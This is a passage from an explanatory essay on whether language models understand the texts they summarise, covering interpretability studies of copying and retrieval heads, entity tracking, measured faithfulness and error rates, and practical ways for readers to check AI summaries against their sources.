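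Llama-3-8B also rewrote a short computer program in a different form that did the same thing. The other models paraphrased less accurately. OLMo had the narrator rereading the poet's lines instead of his own comments, and Pythia added that he agreed with them. These are a few printed examples, and the researchers did not measure how often such paraphrasing happens. They chose 32 because it produced paraphrase without stopping the copying altogether.

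Disabling part of the network made the output more abstractive, though it is very unlikely to have improved the model's understanding. Conversely, Llama-2-7B could still copy English words without its token heads, so a route that carries meaning can evidently produce verbatim text. When the most natural way to express a meaning is the word the source used, the result looks the same as token copying.

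Long copied passages are somewhat more informative. The Nabokov example suggests that reproducing a whole sentence exactly depends on token heads, so they probably contributed to any summary with a high density. But an intact model can use both routes at once, so a word-for-word sentence in a summary is not evidence that the model failed to process the sentence's meaning.

These findings concern the meaning of words and names. The fact that a head carries "waxwing" as a unit doesn't mean it also carries how a pool's closure affected three clubs, so concept heads alone fall well short of comprehension. The experiments also used copying and translation, not summarising, and none of the models had been instruction-tuned.

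### Retrieval heads

Earlier work on a related kind of head suggests that instruction tuning may not change how models copy very much. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. The sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. The researchers looked for heads that attended most strongly to a token of the hidden sentence as the model wrote that same token. They called a head a retrieval head if it did this for at least 10% of the sentence's tokens on average.

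Only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified. Base models and the versions trained from them, including chat models, had largely the same ones, with head scores correlated above 0.8. So if instruction tuning changes how much a model copies, it may do so mainly by changing when the model uses these heads. This may not be true of concept heads, which Wu and colleagues did not test.

With some of its retrieval heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge, a fluent and plausible answer that had nothing to do with the hidden sentence, much like the recall summary of the Harwick item. Disabling the heads made little difference when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training. This could help identify recall in summaries, because statements a model still makes with its retrieval heads disabled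 probably did not come from the source.

However, the method looks for heads that copy tokens exactly, so it may miss heads that retrieve information for a paraphrase or an inference, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead selected heads by how much attention a question put on its answer in a text. They concluded that these heads, too, mainly match tokens, and that in Llama and Mistral they resemble induction heads. But token matching in this sense evidently involves more than identical wording, because the selected heads also helped to find passages that shared no words with the question. On those passages, they scored up to 24.2 points higher than a program that searches for matching words.

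One study of instruction-tuned models includes summarisation, although only indirectly. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, disabled the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected its answers to ordinary requests. They then trained the intact model to prefer its own answers to those of the damaged version. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with the same number of other heads disabled. These are the scores on inputs of 128,000 tokens:

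| Training | Writing with citations | Ranking passages | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.09 | 13.73 | 27.81 |
| Retrieval heads disabled in the rejected answers | 5.25 | 18.16 | 33.45 |
| Other heads disabled in the rejected answers | 3.45 | 11.38 | 34.62 |

Targeting retrieval heads helped with citations and ranking, where the model has to find particular passages. Summaries improved just as much when Ma and Okazaki disabled other heads, and a second set of training data gave the same pattern. This might mean that summarising depends less on exact retrieval than citation and ranking do, or that almost any training of this kind raises the summarisation score. Ma and Okazaki used the damaged model to produce training data, not to study how it summarises, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

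### The search for a summarisation circuit

A circuit is a group of components that together carry out a task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, Mishra (2025) tried to find one for summarising by comparing GPT-2 before and after training on news summaries. The model has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After training, 62% of its attention heads focused on fewer tokens. Mishra took this as a shift towards selecting information, and placed a "summarization circuit" mainly in layers 2, 3 and 5, based on how much those layers had changed.

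Mishra then trained only some added parameters in those three layers. The summaries scored 0.182 on ROUGE-1, compared with 0.148 when the added parameters were not limited to those layers and 0.186 when Mishra trained the whole model. This suggests that adjusting the three layers is enough for most of the improvement. But the three-layer version also used a different learning rate and batch size, and Mishra reports no comparison with three other layers, so the gain might have had little to do with which layers were trained.

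A component that changes during training isn't necessarily the one responsible for summarising, either. Mishra acknowledges doing no systematic ablation, and the paper is inconsistent about which layers changed most, naming layers 5 to 8 in some places. The model was also a poor summariser. Its best ROUGE-1 score, equivalent to 18.6 out of 100, was less than half of what See and colleagues got by taking the first three sentences of articles from the same news sources. The paper is an early attempt to address the right question, but it is not good evidence about how a capable model summarises.

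### Keeping track of people and objects

Understanding the Harwick item also requires a model to keep track of who did what and how things changed. Researchers often look for this information with a probe, a simple program trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes can make models look more capable than they are. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* describes a 2021 study that seemed to find the changing states of objects inside models. Others later showed that most of the probe's accuracy came from trivial cases. Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

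In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) showed that some of this information does affect the output. They studied three instruction-tuned models with 14 to 405 billion parameters. The models read stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and had to say what one of the characters believes a container holds.

Suppose the first character pours beer and the second pours coffee, and the right answer is "coffee". In a second story the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the model's internal activity at the end of the second story into its run on the first:

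- When they copied it from a late layer, the model answered "tea". By that stage, the activity contained the answer itself.
- When they copied it from certain middle layers, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories.

The second result is more revealing. At that stage, the activity apparently represented something like "the drink mentioned first", and the model used it to find the first drink in the original story. Simply associating certain words with certain answers would not have led the model to write "beer". The model therefore had a representation of which drink belonged to whom, separate from the drink's name, and used it to answer. However, the stories were very simple, and the researchers ran these tests on 80 stories whose questions the model already answered correctly.

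Stories in which things change are harder. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, removes them or moves them between boxes. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised in code, and repeated many of the tests on Llama-3.1-70B. When the text ended with a question about one box, a probe identified that box's contents with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). A probe for the contents of all the boxes was right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%). The model seems to collect the relevant facts when asked instead of updating a full record of the boxes as it reads, although a simple probe could miss a record stored in a complicated form.

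This might help explain why a model can answer a question about a point its summary left out, because only the question identifies which facts to collect. Nobody has tested this explanation on summaries.

Tang and colleagues also found information that probes could read but the model didn't use. After a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes of the model's activity at both "jar" and "2" could detect that the jar had been removed. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at "2" didn't change the answer. So the model marked the jar as gone without using the record of which box it had left.

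A model that uses that shortcut should make a specific mistake. Suppose Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0. The 13-billion-parameter model left the pill out of Box 3 as well in 56% of such cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 27%. Erasing the mark corrected nearly three quarters of these errors. A model summarising a news article would make the equivalent mistake if it read that the school had cancelled its gala and then omitted a different gala that was still going ahead.

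*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) also used interventions, to study how a model updates its record when two boxes swap contents. Its texts had a single swap and objects with one-token names, and it is unclear whether the same circuit works in ordinary stories. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* used more natural stories, but measured only what models wrote and the probabilities they assigned to continuations, so it can't identify a mechanism. Instruction tuning improved the accuracy of the models' stated answers by up to 52.4 percentage points, but did not make them better at assigning a higher probability to the correct continuation. The base models could already track the objects, and tuning mostly helped them answer questions about those objects.

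These studies cover people, objects and simple changes of place or ownership, but not causes, motives or the importance of an event, which a good summary also depends on.

### An experiment that would settle more

A decisive experiment would disable parts of an instruction-tuned model while it summarised unpublished texts. The researchers would first use Feucht and colleagues' scores to find the model's token heads and concept heads. They would then request several summaries of each text under four conditions: with the model intact, with token heads disabled, with concept heads disabled, and with the same number of randomly chosen heads disabled. The last condition is a necessary control because any damage to the model might make its summaries worse.

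If disabling the token heads removed the copied phrases but the summary still said that organised swimming in Harwick had collapsed, token copying would have affected only the wording. If the summary also lost its main points, and disabling random heads did not do this, the model would have depended on token copying for its content. Neither result would distinguish comprehension from rewording one sentence at a time, since a model could reword sentences using concept heads alone.

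To separate those two, the researchers could transfer a fact between an English and a German version of the item. In the English version, the council can't pay for the repair, while in the German one it has already set the money aside. They would find where the model represents the council's finances, copy that activity from the German run into the English run, and have the model write an English summary. If the model only reworded the text, just its sentence about the money would change. If it wrote from a representation of the whole situation, it would also describe the closure as temporary, while still reporting that the clubs had lost half their members.

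Such a result would come close to showing comprehension in the working sense, because the model would have used the same representation in both languages and drawn an inference from it. A failure would be harder to interpret. The model might store the fact in several places, so that changing one had no effect, or the researchers might have copied the wrong activity.

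## Deciding how far to trust a summary

People who rely on a summary usually have the source too, and perhaps a few minutes to compare them. Most can't disable a model's attention heads, and few have time to request ten summaries of an altered source. Knowing how a model might have produced a statement still helps them, because splicing, rewording, recall and generalising tend to cause different errors.

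### Four kinds of error

Here is one faulty summary of the Harwick item for each:

| How the model produced it | Faulty summary | What is wrong | How a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing | "The town of Harwick closed its only swimming pool in March, after the lifeguards found other jobs." | The item gives the cracked roof as the reason for the closure | The halves come from different sentences, and the item has something else after "after" |
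| Rewording each sentence | "Engineers discovered cracks in the roof of Harwick's pool. Repairs would come to £2 million. Three clubs have shrunk, and the school's gala is off." | It never mentions that the pool has closed | The summary gives no reason for the clubs to have shrunk |
| Recall | "Harwick has closed its 1970s swimming pool because of cracks in the roof." | The item doesn't mention when the pool was built | A search of the item for "1970s" finds nothing |
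| Faulty generalisation | "Sports clubs in Harwick have lost half their members." | The item covers only three water sports clubs | Asking "which clubs?" gives a narrower answer in the item |

Every word of the spliced sentence appears in the item, so its coverage is 1. Its density is 9.2, slightly higher than that of the accurate copied summary. No measure of copying would therefore reveal the error.

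To study how often copying misleads, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (*Extractive is not Faithful*, 2022) had people examine 1,600 news summaries from 16 systems that could only extract sentences or parts of sentences. One article explained that climbers leave thousands of pounds of rubbish on Mount Everest, so an Indian army team planned to collect some of it. One system skipped the sentences about rubbish, so its summary seemed to say that the team was going because most climbers fail to reach the top. Another linked the deaths of more than 200 climbers to the clean-up, as if they had died collecting rubbish.

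About 30% of the summaries had a problem like this, but most were milder than the Everest examples. In 15.4% of the summaries, a word like "he" or "that" had nothing clear to refer to, and 10.7% contained a loose connection, such as an opening "but" with nothing before it. A word referred to the wrong thing in 3.9%, and 1.1% contained a false connection. An instruction-tuned model can replace a stray "he" with a name, so the milder problems are probably rarer now. However, making sentences flow together can also hide a false connection, as it did when the pointer-generator wrote about Buhari and corruption.

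A reader who checks a reworded summary one sentence at a time may find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the summary omits. Facts the model recalled are easier to find but harder to judge, since some of them are true. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses FaithBench, in which people labelled 750 summaries by ten models. The labellers called an addition "benign" if general knowledge supported it but the article did not contain it. A benign addition was the worst fault in 84 of the summaries. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators make a similar distinction by searching the web to see whether outside knowledge could verify a statement that the source doesn't directly support.

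Whether an addition is harmless depends on what the summary is for. The year a pool was built might help a newspaper reader, but a lawyer who summarises a witness's statement must not add anything the witness didn't say, even if it is true.

### More copying, fewer errors

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, showed how strongly copying affects measured faithfulness. They sorted training examples into four groups by how much of each summary's wording came from its source, then trained a copy of BART, an older transformer, on each group. One task was to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three crowd workers judged each headline for 200 articles:

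| Training examples | Coverage of the model's headlines | Judgements of "faithful" |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| All examples | 76.1% | 83.3% |

On a second task, summarising paragraphs of how-to articles, faithfulness rose from 67.8% to 91.1% as coverage rose from 81.3% to 90.2%.

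A developer could therefore make a system more faithful just by making it copy more. To separate this from a real improvement in rewording, Ladhak and colleagues compare each system with what the four models would achieve at the same coverage. If $F$ is a system's faithfulness, $c$ its coverage and $F_0(c)$ the faithfulness on a line drawn through the four models' results, the improvement that copying doesn't explain is

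$$E=F-F_0(c).$$

One existing method, which drops the training examples that a model predicts worst, raised the faithfulness of headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also raised coverage to 79.6%, where the line gives about 87.8%, so $E$ is about −0.6 and copying can account for the whole gain. Ladhak and colleagues also built a system that generates a headline with each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a trained checker accepts. Its faithfulness was only 84.2%, but its coverage was 64.6%, where the line gives about 81.7%. $E$ is about 2.5, so this system was better at rewording accurately even though its faithfulness score was lower.

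The trade-off is a tendency that a system can avoid. When the researchers used the crowd workers' judgements to pick the best of the four headlines for each article, faithfulness reached 98% with a coverage of 63.6%. The 98% is somewhat inflated because they used the same judgements to choose the headlines and to score them. Still, most articles evidently had a faithful headline with little copying.

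### Why copying is safer without comprehension

A copied sentence is usually accurate because the person who wrote it understood the subject, and a program can copy it without that understanding. In Zhang, Wan and Bansal's comparison, the system with the fewest problems printed the first three sentences of each article. The two systems with the most problems selected the passages that best matched a human summary. Those passages were further apart in the article, so the summaries lost the context that connected them.

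GPT-2 became more accurate when Ziegler and colleagues' training taught it to copy. A high faithfulness score therefore can't show comprehension unless the summary also rewords or combines what it reports. Counting only errors can also lead readers to overlook comprehension, because a model that attempts a difficult inference risks an error that a copying model would never make.

### Whether the trade-off holds for newer models

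Two studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the same models were more faithful when made to copy more. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* compared prompts for answering questions from supplied passages. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 91 out of 100 on two automatic measures of faithfulness when it answered by selecting and reordering sentences from the passages, and 72 to 75 when prompts asked it to attribute its answers or add citations. The difference is large, but automatic measures may score a copied sentence higher than an equally accurate paraphrase.

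Iyer and Caragea had human judges compare 50 pairs of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, written with and without the bonus for copying pairs of tokens. The judges found the summary written with the bonus more faithful in 9 pairs, less faithful in 4 and equally faithful in 37. Iyer and Caragea call the improvement significant, but if the bonus made no difference, the 13 pairs that weren't ties would still split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time. On informativeness, the judges slightly preferred the summaries written without the bonus, by 26 to 24.

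Comparisons between writers give mixed evidence on whether more extractive summaries are more faithful. Yuan and Zhang's reasoning models were both relatively extractive and relatively faithful, but Liu and colleagues' human writers were more faithful than the 2026 models even though they used a more varied vocabulary.

Making a given model copy more probably still reduces its errors, although the best evidence comes from question answering. It is less safe to assume that, of two different models, the one that copies more is more faithful, because the other may be better at rewording. Settling this for the strongest current models would require repeating Ladhak and colleagues' comparison at equal coverage, with human judges.

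### How often summaries contain errors

Reported error rates for summaries of supplied documents vary widely. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports unfaithfulness rates of 1.2% for ALLaM, 9.0% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama and 15.7% for Jais-70B. The study attributes ALLaM's result to its specialisation in a language, but ALLaM and Jais are both designed mainly for Arabic, so specialisation can't be the whole explanation. Limiting the length of summaries lowered Llama's rate to 5.6% but raised Jais's to 18.2%. Shorter summaries have fewer places for errors, so a lower rate may partly reflect lost content.

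The best-known ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. It ranks models by the share of their summaries in which a program detects unsupported content. According to *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), Vectara's 2026 figures were above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. These models all date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Reasoning models also did considerably worse than others in Vectara's ranking, whereas Yuan and Zhang found them more faithful. The two used different texts and checking programs, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

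Those programs are far from reliable. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work for Vectara, tested an open version of the company's detector on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It averaged 66%, where guessing would score 50%, and no existing detector reached 78%.

People who check summaries by hand also find plenty of errors, though in small samples. For *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 summaries of clinical trials from 1 to 3, where 3 means fully faithful. The summaries averaged 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, and their numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. Summaries for patients scored slightly worse on unsupported claims. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses to queries about a supplied set of documents, a task similar but not identical to summarising. Twelve contained unsupported content: 6 of ChatGPT's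 15, 4 of Gemini's 10 and 2 of the 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages. NotebookLM's lower count is encouraging, but the difference of four responses between it and ChatGPT could be chance.

A published error rate also depends on what counts as an error. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tells its judge model to accept only claims that the source directly supports or trivially entails, and to reject a sentence when in doubt. Under such a rule, a sound conclusion such as "organised swimming in Harwick has collapsed" might count as an error. Readers therefore need to know what a published rate measures before applying it to their own documents.

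### From one claim to a whole summary

A low error rate per claim can still mean many faulty summaries. Suppose each claim has a 97% chance of being accurate, and errors are independent, so that one wrong claim doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a summary of ten claims contains no error is

$$0.97^{10}\approx 0.74.$$

If each claim in a summary independently had a 97% chance of being accurate, about one in four ten-claim summaries would contain at least one error. With 20 claims, only 54% of summaries would be error-free. For 95% of ten-claim summaries to be error-free, each claim would need about a 99.5% chance of being accurate.

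Errors probably aren't independent, because a model that misreads who did something may repeat the mistake in several sentences. If 97% of claims are accurate, 100 summaries of ten claims each contain about 30 wrong claims. Ninety of the summaries would be free of error if the wrong claims always came three to a summary, but only 70 would be if each fell in a different summary.

The responses in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* suggest that errors cluster. Gemini's four faulty responses averaged four errors each, or about 16 in total. If those errors had fallen at random among its ten responses, we would expect about two responses to have no errors, but six had none.

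Spot checks are more useful when a summary contains several errors. If one of ten claims is wrong, a reader who checks three at random has a 70% chance of missing it. If three are wrong, the chance of missing all of them falls to 29%. A reader who finds one error should therefore check the rest of the summary more carefully than planned.

### Asking another model to check

A second model can check more claims than a person has time for. Tamber and colleagues' best checker, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, caught 322 of 396 seriously faulty summaries in FaithBench and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. At these rates, a checker given 1,000 summaries, 100 of them faulty, would catch 81 of the faulty ones and miss 19, but it would also flag about 120 sound ones. Most of its warnings would be false alarms, and about 2% of the summaries it passed would be faulty.

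FaithBench consists of articles that earlier detectors disagreed about, so ordinary articles might be easier. But the checker had nine other summaries of the same article, with people's verdicts on them, which a normal user wouldn't have.

Some errors are especially hard for models to catch. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a study of conversation summaries, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had trouble detecting sentences that changed the meaning of what someone had said. The researchers suspect that the models tolerate such changes more than people do. A model checking a summary could also tolerate a false connection or an exaggerated claim, because most of the words match the source.

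### A false summary can change what people remember

An experiment published in September 2026 suggests that people who already know the source are not well placed to catch errors in a summary. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. One or two days later, the participants read a summary of the video and answered questions about what they had seen.

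The experiment had 331 participants. Those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% of the time for those whose summary named the wrong sign. There were two possible answers, so the second group did slightly worse than chance. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), people were just as likely to be misled when told that an AI wrote the summary, and familiarity with AI didn't protect them.

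The experiment used a video as its source, so it doesn't measure how well models summarise text. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that the researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written ones to name the wrong sign. The results therefore show what happens when a summary contains a plausible error, but not how often summaries contain one.

The accurate summaries may account for part of the 39-point difference, because they would have reminded people who had forgotten the sign. The test also can't fully distinguish people whose memory changed from people who forgot and trusted the summary, but both lead someone checking a summary to the same mistake.

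The researchers separately had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarise the videos. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. The omission is remarkable, but the models may have failed to detect the collision rather than failed to identify it as important. The test also used only two very similar clips and one prompt, so it is a poor basis for a general error rate.

Text can have similar effects. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and some then discussed it with GPT-4o. As the title indicates, false details in the conversation could lead to false memories. Someone who attended a meeting or read a report last week should therefore, if possible, note what they remember before reading a summary of it, and then check the summary against the recording or the text.

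### Checking in proportion to the stakes

Someone who only wants to know whether an article is worth reading can usually trust a summary without checking it, because the worst likely outcome is that they read a dull article or miss a good one.

Before repeating a claim, a reader should trace it to a passage in the source. They can ask the model to quote the sentence behind each claim, then search the document for it, since models sometimes misquote. If a claim combines two passages, the reader should check the word that joins them, such as "after" or "because", since the source may not connect them. They should also check every number against the source, along with its unit and what it counts. In the Harwick item, "half" refers to the members of three clubs, and £2 million is the cost of a repair that nobody has paid for.

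Words and phrases that set the scope of a claim, such as "all", "most", "may", "only", "in this trial" and "over 26 weeks", need the same attention. Readers can spot a missing qualification more easily if they read the source's sentence first and ask what it leaves open.

When time is short, it makes sense to check the claims one plans to use, then a few incidental details. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested summaries of book-length texts and found that sentences unrelated to any of a text's key facts were notably less faithful than the others. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and newer models may not show the same pattern.

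A reader who will use a summary instead of the source to make a decision also needs to look for what is missing. The source's headings, opening and conclusion show which topics the summary should probably cover, and searching the source for "but", "however", "unless" and "except" finds many of the qualifications it may have dropped. Omissions and changes of emphasis can alter a decision even if every statement in the summary is true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an AI summary of a positive review, but 52% of the time after reading the original. The researchers attribute the effect to subtle changes in framing. A reader might not notice such changes by tracing each claim to its source, so reading a few of the original passages in full is worthwhile.

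With stakes like these, the reader should also ask the model questions whose answers lie in several parts of the text. For the Harwick item, the reader could ask, "If someone gave the council £2 million tomorrow, what would still stand in the way of a school gala?" A good answer would mention that the roof needs repairing, the lifeguards have left and the leader expects the pool to stay shut this year. The reader should then ask the model which passages its answer relies on and read them, because a confident answer may also be wrong. Even a correct answer doesn't verify the summary's other claims.

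When an omission could do serious harm, the only adequate check is to read the source. This applies to a contract, a court ruling or the warnings for a medicine, where one exception can reverse the advice. Checking a summary's sentences won't reveal a clause it leaves out, and a reader who doesn't know the clause exists can't ask about it. The secretary of Harwick's swimming club can use a summary to navigate the lease for a pool, but should read every page before signing.
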